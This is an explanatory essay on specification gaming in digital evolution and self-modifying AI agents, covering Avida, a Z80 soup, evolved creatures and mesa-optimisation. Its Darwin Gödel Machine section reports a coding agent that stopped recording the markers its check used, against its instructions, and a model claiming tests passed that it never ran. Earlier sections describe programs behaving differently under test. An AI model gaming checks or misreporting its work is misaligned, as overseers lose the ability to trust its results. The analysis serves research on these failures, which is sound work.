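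Avida's organisms descend from a self-copying program written by people. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started from random bytes instead, so the ability to copy and the ability to do useful work both had to evolve. Several of them had also worked on *Computational Life*, and their soup builds on its Z80 version.

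It holds 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 grids, or niches. Each niche has its own task, which is to evaluate a polynomial such as $2n$ or $n^3 + n^2 + n$. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops of repeated addition.

In every epoch, the system changes a random byte in about one program in 64. It then draws pairs of programs and puts the first of each pair through a test called validation. The program runs alone on three different whole numbers between 0 and 15, and it passes if all three answers are right. The result determines the probability $p$ that the pair will interact:

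$$p = \begin{cases} 1 - C\,\dfrac{k}{512} & \text{if the program passes} \\[2ex] 0.3 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ is the average number of instructions the program executed in the three runs, 512 is the maximum for one run, and $C$, normally 0.3, sets the penalty for long running times. An interaction joins the two programs and runs them as in the earlier soup. The partner is usually a neighbour, but in 5 per cent of cases it can come from any niche.

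Passing the test gives a program more chances to meet a partner but does not copy it, so the program needs its own copying code to use those chances.

Programs that could both copy themselves and solve tasks evolved reliably within a million epochs. Solutions to the 18 linear tasks evolved in the large majority of runs, solutions to quadratic tasks in roughly 50 to 60 per cent, and solutions to cubic tasks in 4 to 7 per cent. In a larger version with 64 niches, one 32-byte program evaluated $n^6 + n^2 + n$ using Horner's method, a nested series of multiplications.

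#### Copying that left no room for work

The first successful replicators displaced programs that solved tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Like the early replicators in *Computational Life*, they copied themselves through the processor's stack, two bytes at a time. A complete copy took sixteen pairs of instructions, which filled all 32 bytes. These replicators nearly always failed the test, but a 30 per cent chance of interaction was enough for them to spread.

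Performance on the tasks recovered when replicators that used LDIR, one of the Z80's block-copying instructions, took over. These needed as few as four bytes to copy themselves, so the rest of the program could hold code for the task. Mutations were also less likely to break this kind of replicator, which is why it took over even in runs without tasks. The takeover was slower in those runs, even though every pair the system drew interacted.

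Cicala and colleagues also disabled LDIR and two related instructions. A replicator that used a loop to copy itself one byte at a time evolved instead. It consistently took over when programs were given tasks, but without tasks it had still not fully taken over after ten million epochs. Requiring useful work therefore changed how the programs reproduced, by favouring those with short copying code.

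#### Easy tasks as steps to hard ones

The niches helped in much the same way as Avida's rewards for simple functions. When the researchers cut off all exchange between niches, no program solved anything harder than a linear task. They then ran populations 32 times as large as a niche on single tasks, and these populations solved at most 15 of the easiest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. A small amount of exchange helped because a program that had solved one polynomial could enter another niche and evolve a solution to a harder one there. With too much exchange, the hard tasks again became less likely to be solved.

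The series of tasks that worked best began with $2n$, $n^2 + n$ and $2n^2 + n$, which the researchers had taken from the ancestry of successful programs. A more obvious series, which began with $n$, $n^2$ and $n^3$, worked less well.

Someone who only wanted solutions would do better to have the system do the copying. In a comparison where the system made exact copies of the programs, they solved quadratic tasks in over 96 per cent of runs on average and cubic tasks in 21 to 31 per cent. The programs could use all 32 bytes for the task, and they had no copying code for a mutation to break.

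### Behaving differently under test

Cicala and colleagues included the penalty on running time to see whether programs would become more efficient, and they did. Across 800 runs at eight penalty levels, stronger penalties were correlated with shorter running times (−0.61), mainly because programs acquired an instruction to halt once they had the answer. The penalty did not change how often programs solved the tasks.

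However, copying also takes time. One program that evolved to double a number executed 55 instructions in validation, 46 of them to copy itself and nine to do everything else. The copying was wasted, because the system throws away the second half of the memory after validation. But the program still needs its copying code for when it meets a partner.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during validation and interaction. The system puts the test number in a part of the processor called register D during validation, but always sets D to zero during interaction. Some programs halt only if D is not zero, so they stop early during validation but go on to copy themselves during interaction. This conditional halting became more common as the penalty increased, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

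Other programs skip the copy step. One that squares numbers does this with four bytes that the processor can read in two ways. If it starts at the first byte, all four form one instruction that loads a value from memory. If it starts at the second, the remaining three set the length of a copy and then make the copy. The program first runs the bytes as a load instruction and adds D to a running total. If the total is zero, it jumps back to the second byte and copies itself.

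On average, this program takes about 26 steps to square a number, less than half as many as the other program takes to double one. It also copies itself during validation when a test number is zero, but zero is among the three test numbers in only 3 of 16 validations. At the normal penalty, leaving out the copy saves 32 to 46 steps and raises the chance of interaction by only two or three percentage points. Over many epochs, even an advantage this small can be enough for a variant to spread.

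#### Ofria's test

Charles Ofria, who directed the Michigan State University laboratory where researchers worked on Avida, had encountered a more troublesome case years earlier. The story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from people who work with evolving software.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They might become less vulnerable to mutations, or they might make up for the damage by performing tasks that let them reproduce faster. He wanted to study the first effect alone, so he had to prevent any increase in reproduction speed. He had the system pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

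Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. After some confusion, Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test, and they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. The system deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents, so it kept those that appeared not to replicate at all. Back in the main population, where the numbers were different, these mutants replicated faster than their ancestors. In Discover's slightly different earlier account, the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested, but in Avida this would also slow their reproduction.

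He first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed their rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not doing it during the test. If it got through the test, it could benefit from the task in the main population for the rest of its life and pass the ability on to its offspring.

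Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population instead of using a separate test. The system removed any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

#### Why no intent is needed

Ofria told Discover that the organisms had in effect said "Let's play dead". It is a vivid way to put it, but the result follows from the way his system removed mutants. A mutant could be faster than its parent or not, both in the test and in the main population, which gives four combinations:

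| | Not faster in the test | Faster in the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Not faster in the population** | Stays, but has no advantage | Deleted |
| **Faster in the population** | Stays and spreads | Deleted |

Only mutants that behave differently inside the test than outside it can both survive it and increase their share of the population. Such mutants may be very rare, but the test removes their faster competitors, so ordinary selection makes them more common without any organism needing to know that a test exists.

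The same reasoning applies to the Z80 programs. Those that copy themselves in both situations interact a little less often, and those that never copy themselves get overwritten. The jump that separates validation from interaction depends only on whether a total is zero, and the program contains no representation of a test or of a person who might be misled by one.

The two cases meant quite different things for the researchers. Ofria's organisms gamed the criterion, since they passed his test while doing exactly what he had set it up to prevent. The Z80 programs gave correct answers and left out a step that was useless during validation, which is closer to an unexpected benefit. Even so, anyone who watched the squaring program only during validation would usually see it calculate and stop, and might conclude that it could not copy itself.

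Random inputs would probably not fully solve the problem in the Z80 soup either. If the system put a random number in register D during interaction, programs could no longer use D to tell interaction from validation. But they could evolve to use the second half of the memory instead, which is blank during validation and normally holds a partner's code during interaction.

### When the coupling holds

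Selection preserves useful work only if programs that do the work every time end up with more copies than programs that leave it out or do it only when the system is checking.

Avida's reward for EQU met this condition. The system checked the output during the organism's ordinary life, so the organism had no separate test to recognise, and it had no easier way to multiply its processor time by 32. Lenski told Discover that the organisms posed no danger outside the laboratory, because they could exist only in Avida's own language. This confinement also helps keep reproduction tied to the task, since an organism that can't run anywhere else can't get processor time that the experimenter hasn't allotted to it.

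In the Z80 soup, programs that failed the test still had a 30 per cent chance of interacting, and the first replicators relied on that chance because it was easier than solving the task. Removing it would have made solving the task necessary for interaction, but it would also have kept nearly all the initial random programs from interacting, and copying might never have evolved. The penalty on running time can also remove the benefit of solving the task. At the highest penalty, 0.7, a program that solves its task but never halts has a 30 per cent chance of interacting, the same as a program that does no work.

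## Evolved solutions that meet the criterion and miss the intention

Avida's organisms copy themselves, so an experimenter can only try to make useful work help them reproduce. Engineers who want a robot controller or a repaired program usually have a script score the candidates and copy only those that score well, like the script that bred programs to free disk space. A candidate can still meet the criterion without doing what the engineers intended. Lehman and colleagues collected many examples, including Ofria's organisms that behaved differently under test.

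### High scores for the wrong behaviour

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks to move their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed the test by giving each creature time to collapse before the measurement began.

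Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, but his attempt to fix a flaw in the scoring made the problem worse. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, which stays at zero for a motionless tower. Some of the new winners were long poles with a heavy top that kicked off, toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. They scored nearly ten times as high as before without jumping.

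GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, favouring versions that pass more tests. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the contents of target files. One version deleted the files, after which it and every other version received perfect scores. Where researchers limited processor time, programs evolved that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. In each case the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour, and eventually they got working repairs.

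### Unexpected solutions that work

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking with broken legs or motors. To give a damaged robot many gaits to try, they varied the share of time each foot spent on the ground and searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination. They assumed that no robot could walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This unexpected result was useful and needed no correction, since a robot that can't use its feet may need to walk this way.

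Laura Grabowski and her colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised steps away from it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to go one step too far. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter that stopped it exactly at the end. But a counter with a fixed number of steps helps only on trails of that length. Someone who wanted an organism that could follow any trail would have to vary the length, and might regard the counter as gaming the criterion.

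Paul Layzell and Jon Bird at the University of Sussex tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, by breeding arrangements of transistors for an oscillating output. According to *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), the resulting circuit behaved more like a radio receiver, producing the desired output by picking up a signal from outside. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) adds that a long track on the circuit board served as the antenna.

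This circuit meets the criterion but not the intention of someone who needs an oscillator, because its output depends on a radio signal that may be absent elsewhere. One fix would be to test the candidates in a shielded room. But Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, were interested in how evolution produces new kinds of sensor, so for them the receiver was a success.

### What the stories leave out

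Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, but their collection of anecdotes cannot show how common it is. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the runs that went as planned, and people are more likely to remember surprising results than expected ones.

The collection may also miss many cases. Scientific papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, and researchers can't report exploits that nobody noticed. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them, but this would still rely on what people remember and admit. A proper estimate would require inspecting the winners of every run from a large number of projects. The stories do show that simple, sensible-looking scores can fail in many kinds of software, even when experienced researchers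 write them.

### How much quality a flawed score selects

The damage also depends on how much a candidate can gain from an exploit. Suppose that each candidate's measured score $M$ is its true quality $V$ plus its exploit value $E$, the points it gains from flaws in the test:

$$M = V + E$$

Let $V$ and $E$ be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $M$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.86, so the best $M$ among a million candidates averages $4.86 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 6.9. Because $V$ and $E$ follow the same distribution, each contributes half of the total on average:

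$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

The winner's quality is therefore about 3.4. A script that measured $V$ directly would find a candidate with a quality of 4.86, so selecting by the flawed score still achieves about 71 per cent of the possible gain.

The split is even because extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution. A candidate could also reach 6.9 with average quality and an exploit worth all 6.9 points, but getting 3.45 points from each is about 150,000 times as likely. If exploits vary more than quality does, the gain in quality shrinks. When $E$ has a standard deviation of 3, the winner's quality averages about 1.5.

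The gain can almost disappear if $E$ has a heavy tail, where enormous values are rare but not negligible. If the chance that an exploit is worth more than $x$ points is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ of at least 1, then one candidate in 10,000 has an exploit worth more than 100 points, and one in a million has one worth more than 1,000. Among a million candidates, the best exploit is worth around 1,000 points, while quality hardly ever exceeds 5. The winner is almost certain to be a candidate with a huge exploit, and its quality is close to that of a candidate picked at random.

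The small remaining gain can be calculated. The density of $E$ is $2/x^3$. A candidate of quality $v$ needs an exploit of only $m - v$ to reach a score of $m$, and for large $m$ this is more likely than an exploit of $m$ by a factor of about $1 + 3v/m$. Averaging over $v$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

which is 0.003 for a score of 1,000. In this example, a longer search produces a worse winner. With only a hundred candidates, the top score is around 10 and the winner's quality averages about 0.3.

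Some of the exploits in these stories are enormous. When a team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert, one of them exploited a bug and raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. But Lehman and colleagues chose their cases for being striking, so the cases are weak evidence of how large exploits usually are. A design's quality and the amount it gains from an exploit may not be independent either, since a body built to fall over is unlikely to be a good walker. A score with a maximum, such as the share of tests passed, limits what an exploit can gain, but a program that returns an empty list and passes every test still outscores any honest repair that fails one.

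### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Random changes produced the candidates in all these stories. A language model can propose changes that make sense, as it did for the Core War programs, and it can propose changes to the code it runs in. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

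Each individual in their system is a coding agent, a language model together with the code that gives it instructions and tools. The model itself stays fixed, and only the surrounding code evolves. The system keeps an archive, which at first contains one simple agent, and repeats four steps:

1. A script picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
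2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks, and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The script tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the script discards it.

The agents cannot change how the script picks parents or maintains the archive, so the researchers still set the rules of selection.

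After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the tasks used for selection and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain may be smaller on the full benchmark because part of the best agent's score came from luck, or from features that happened to suit the selection tasks.

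Most of the gain was still real. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice the original share. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench result only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. A human engineer might have made the same improvements, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

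Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent had to make all the modifications, and a version that always built on the latest agent also did worse. The archive helped because a poor agent could still have good descendants. Two agents in the best SWE-bench agent's ancestry scored lower than their parents, much as harmful mutations preceded EQU in Avida.

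#### The missing markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve a fix for a fault in the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a long history, the model sometimes wrote a tool's command and results as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool use, the agent's code recorded special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitation. An agent with no imitation at all could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model, so a perfect score was 2.0.

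During 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its lineage had tried several methods, including removing invented tool use from the output. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications by no longer recording the markers the test relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The model still invented tool use, but the test could no longer detect it.

A comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format". The change may have been careless tidying or an attempt to pass the test, and either would have received the same score. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. When they left the functions visible, the agents gamed the test more often. Random mutation, by contrast, is no more likely to hit a flaw when the test is visible, because it doesn't involve reading the test.

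Later systems have changed other parts of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as a system whose modification procedure can itself be modified. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. Judging agents by their descendants would not by itself expose missing markers, because the descendants could inherit the exploit and its high score.

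### Faster search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use the missing markers as an example of a more general result. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only those who chose the successful one reproduce. Suppose that action $a$ succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise action $b$ does. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fraction $p$ of its members choose $a$. If they all chose the same action, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed. A lineage in which a fraction $f$ choose $a$ loses an average amount of logarithmic growth per generation, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret:

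$$R_p(f) = p \log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The environment then changes permanently, so that the best fraction moves from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. Part of the population already behaves in the new best way, while the rest still follows the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population can adapt:

- **Darwinian evolution:** behaviours stay fixed, and the adapted lineage has to outgrow the other.
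- **Lamarckian evolution:** the other lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap to the best behaviour, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- **Agent-directed evolution:** before learning, the other lineage generates $n$ variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum $\rho$, and an evaluator keeps the best.

In simulations that started with one adapted individual in 10,000, cutting regret to 1 per cent of its initial value took about 145 generations of Darwinian evolution, 22 of Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 of agent-directed evolution with a single variant.

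Theorem 5 examines agent-directed evolution with an evaluator that has the wrong target, $\tilde{p}$. Search and learning both move the lineage towards $\tilde{p}$, but reproduction still depends on the real environment. The theorem assumes that $\tilde{p}$ differs from both the old and the new best behaviour, that the lineage generates at least one variant per generation, and that some but not all of the population is adapted at the start. It has three parts:

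1. Measured against $\tilde{p}$, the searching lineage's regret falls exponentially at the rate $-2\log(1-\lambda) + 2G_n(\rho)$, where $G_n(\rho)$ is the contribution of search and increases with the number of variants. This is the same rate as with a correct target.
2. The searching lineage's true regret approaches $R_{p_{\text{new}}}(\tilde{p})$, which is greater than zero however many variants it generates.
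3. The true regret of the whole population still falls to zero, at the rate $2R_{p_{\text{new}}}(\tilde{p})$, because the adapted lineage eventually outgrows the searching one.

In the simulations, for example, the best fraction moves from 0.4 to 0.6. With an evaluator target of 0.7, the searching lineage typically passes close to 0.6 in about the third generation, then continues to 0.7. Its true regret starts at 0.081, drops almost to zero and then rises to 0.023, while its measured performance improves throughout. The descendants of the adapted individuals take roughly 400 generations to make up half the population. If the target were 0.65, the lasting error would be smaller, but the correction would take about 1,700 generations, because the adapted lineage would have less of an advantage.

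The error's persistence follows almost directly from the assumption that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target. The eventual recovery is less obvious. It requires an adapted lineage that never changes and an environment that rewards true quality regardless of the evaluator's output. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such environment. Its test scores determine which agents are likely to become parents, so an honest agent cannot out-reproduce the one without markers by being more useful.

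Lo and Zhao also treat the evaluator's error as fixed, so more search only brings the lineage to the wrong target sooner. If exploits are heavy-tailed, more search also lowers the winner's quality.

### Repairing one exploit at a time

Engineers can patch each exploit when they find it, and this has often worked. After Sims closed the loopholes, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving, and Ofria eventually found a reliable way to remove faster mutants.

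William Punch and a group of physicists tried to use an evolutionary program to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next solution violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

How well patching works depends on how many different exploits there are. In the heavy-tailed example, about 40,000 of the million candidates have an exploit worth more than 5 points, which outweighs almost any difference in quality. A few patches will stop all of these candidates if they share a few exploits, but if each has a different one, patching the hundred largest still leaves one worth about 100 points.

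Someone also has to notice the exploit. Krcah understood his high scores only when he watched the creatures topple. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues were trying to infer the structure of underground rock from echoes, and they were delighted with their high-scoring solutions until an expert in seismic data dismissed them as absurd. Some evolved designs are hard to check even for the people who bred them. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell often could not work out how their circuits functioned, including those that broke no rules. Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score in the case of the missing markers to a particular edit because their archive records each agent's lineage.

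Lo and Zhao recommend testing an improvement independently before keeping or deploying it. However, a test that decides which variants to keep becomes part of the selection criterion, as Ofria's did. Variants that pass it for the wrong reasons can then spread. Researchers can hold some tests back and use them only to judge the final result. But if they restart the search after every failure until a winner passes, they are selecting on those tests too, though much more weakly.

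## Evolved organisms with goals of their own

Sims's falling towers and the sorting program that returned an empty list scored well without representing a goal. Selection can also produce agents that do have goals, and those goals may differ from the selection criterion.

Selection builds in aims partly because an animal's total number of offspring comes too late for the animal to learn from it. *Learning and evolution* explains that the animal's senses supply information all the time, but that this information shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution may solve this problem by giving the animal a way to turn sensations into signals of success or failure, as pain does for injuries.

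### Creatures that inherit what to want

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) applied this idea to simulated creatures that live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature has two small neural networks, which are sets of simple units linked by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Both networks take in the creature's surroundings and internal state. The evaluation network rates how good the situation is with a single number, and the action network picks one of four directions to move. A creature inherits the weights of both networks, but only the action network's weights change during its life.

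At every step, the creature compares its current evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation has risen, learning makes the last action more likely in similar circumstances. If it has fallen, learning makes that action less likely. Suppose a creature's evaluation network gives 0.3 for empty ground and 0.6 for ground with a plant nearby. A step from empty ground towards a plant then raises the evaluation by 0.3, so the creature learns to approach plants. A creature that inherited the opposite values would learn to avoid plants just as efficiently, and would starve.

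Creatures that collect enough energy reproduce, with occasional mutations, and no script scores them. They pass on the weights they were born with but nothing they have learned. The evaluation network is a simple evolved goal, because it represents which situations are better and guides the creature's choices through learning. The programmers did not choose the targets here, unlike the programmed targets that the philosopher Maarten Boudry has argued are not drives.

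Mitchell reports in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* that Ackley and Littman ran 100 populations of each of five kinds until they died out or reached a million steps. Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest, though only slightly longer than those that learned without evolving. Populations that evolved without learning did little better than creatures with fixed random weights, and both did worse than creatures that moved at random. Ackley and Littman suggested that "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function". A random evaluation network may happen to favour food, and the creature can then learn how to get it.

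The original paper included no statistical tests and few of the settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the system and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping each after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
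| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Like the old results, the new ones show that learning is important, although fixed weights now do better than random movement. The trials were too short to show what evolution would achieve in the long run. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules. Creatures that learned with these rules but did not evolve survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the creatures whose networks both learned and evolved.

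#### When a goal is no longer needed

Ackley and Littman continued one successful run far beyond the original limit to see which genes mattered at different times. Mutation affects all genes equally, so if a gene hardly changes, creatures with altered versions of it have probably left few offspring. For comparison, the researchers had included some genes that did nothing, and these changed fastest.

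During the first 600,000 steps, the genes for evaluating food changed most slowly. After that, the genes for food-related actions changed most slowly, and the evaluation genes varied more. Early creatures had to learn to approach food, so they needed an evaluation network that valued being near it. Later creatures approached food from birth, so they could eat even if their evaluation of food was slightly wrong, and selection preserved that goal less strictly.

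Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Learning keeps creatures alive long enough for an inborn version of the same behaviour to evolve. The evidence here comes from one run, in which the population eventually died out. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) note in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that nobody had determined how strong the effect was.

### Why the fittest agent may not want fitness

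These creatures had an easy way to evolve suitable goals because their evaluation networks received their health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities largely determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, gave their agents less help. Their worlds had sixteen states and four possible actions. Some states raised an agent's fitness and others lowered it, but the agent received no input showing which were which.

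In some of these worlds, agents evolved fairly accurate evaluations of how their actions affected fitness. The evaluations were also systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved the agents' behaviour. An agent can benefit from a wrong idea of what is good for it if that idea leads it to learn something useful.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such useful distortions directly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that bring it more reward, and a programmer normally decides what earns the reward. Singh and colleagues instead searched for the reward function $r$ that would make a particular learner fittest:

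$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $h$ is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from $r$, $F(h)$ is the agent's fitness, and the average is over the environments it might live in. Fitness itself is one candidate for $r$, so the best reward does at least as well as fitness, and it can do much better.

#### The bird and the worms

In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid. Walls turn the rows into corridors with dead ends on the right. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats.

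The bird cannot see a worm until they are on the same square. It counts what has followed each action in each situation, and uses these counts to plan. But it defines a situation only by where it is, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is present, so its plans take no account of which corridors it has just searched.

The researchers tried rewards of the form

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

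where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The expression in brackets is 0 if the bird did so one step ago, 0.5 if it did so two steps ago, and close to 1 if it has not done so for a long time. The two weights $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$ determine how much the bird values eating and novelty.

| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten (average) |
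|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that values only eating usually gets stuck after its first worm. Based on its counts, it expects food at the end of that corridor, so it keeps going back, but no worm can appear there until it has eaten one somewhere else. It also assumes that any action it has never tried will change nothing, so it has no reason to explore. The random bird does better because it sometimes wanders into the right corridor.

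With the best reward, the bird searches the corridors systematically, because the places it has neglected longest are the most rewarding. It gets nearly seven times as much reward for an action it has not taken for a long time as for eating, yet it eats hundreds of times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating. Without the small reward for eating, though, it would mostly ignore the worms it found.

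In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive from the start, so the agent already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. Some other rewards led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat.

These results depend on the agents' limitations. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable way of learning could manage with a simple reward for fitness. They also chose which features a reward could use, and searched through the possible rewards themselves instead of letting agents reproduce. The experiments therefore show which goals selection would favour if they arose, but give little evidence of how easily they would arise.

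### The argument from human evolution

People are the usual example of agents whose goals differ from the criterion that selected them. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants or helped their relatives to do so.
2. Our ancestors knew nothing about genes. They inherited desires for things such as food, sex and status.
3. In the conditions they lived in, people who satisfied these desires also tended to leave more descendants.
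4. Contraception allows people to have sex without having children, and many people who understand this choose to use it.
5. Selection for reproduction has therefore produced intelligent agents who knowingly pursue other things, even at the expense of reproduction.

The bird's preference for novelty makes the second step easier to understand. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a similar point about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by aiming to do so, but anyone who understands less would leave more by valuing eating and sex for themselves.

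The fourth step describes a recent development, since modern contraceptives have existed for only a few generations. If the wish for children is partly heritable, selection now favours people who want more of them. Many people also want children, so their goals have not separated completely from reproduction.

Evolution also does not try to maximise fitness, so people have not abandoned a goal that a creator intended for them. But they show that evolved goals can differ from a selection criterion. Whether this tells us much about AI depends on how closely the training of AI systems resembles evolution.

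### Goals that training might produce

Most AI developers train a single neural network instead of breeding a population. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve its performance on a training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that this process might produce a network that itself works by optimisation, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Such a network would search through possible plans and pick the one that ranks highest by some standard represented inside it.

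Training changes the network according to its outputs, without checking the network's internal standard. A standard that differs from the training objective could therefore persist, as long as it produces good outputs during training. The paper calls this the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem arises when the training objective itself does not match what the developers want. The agent that stopped recording markers to get a perfect score illustrates the outer problem, because it exploited a mistake in the written test.

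The paper describes its argument as "still only speculative". If training rarely produces mesa-optimizers, their objectives are not a concern. Ackley and Littman's creatures and the foraging bird are not evidence of how often it does, because researchers gave those agents an evaluation network or a reward, and evolution or search only determined what it would favour. To produce a mesa-optimizer, training would have to create both the internal search and the standard that guides it. Human evolution produced both, which makes it an important example for the argument.

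#### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this example misleads people. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he points out that evolution influenced people's values indirectly, through genes that affect how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. People then form their values through a lifetime of experience. Similarly, in Ackley and Littman's model, evolution sets the evaluation network, and the action network learns from it. Training directly adjusts the weights that produce an AI system's behaviour, so Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better comparison. It also offers far more evidence, because billions of people have formed values this way, while the human species evolved only once.

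In a second essay, published in 2023, Pope also rejected human history as evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. Human abilities advanced quickly once culture allowed people to pass on what they had learned, which genes could not do. In his view, AI training has no similar obstacle whose removal would cause such a jump.

Even if much of this is right, human evolution still shows that selecting agents by a criterion does not guarantee that they will want to satisfy it, though it may tell us little about how likely a mismatch is in AI training. Learning within a lifetime offers no guarantee either. People's values are clearly related to what their brains reward, but people do not simply want as much of that reward signal as possible, and many would refuse a drug that provided it.

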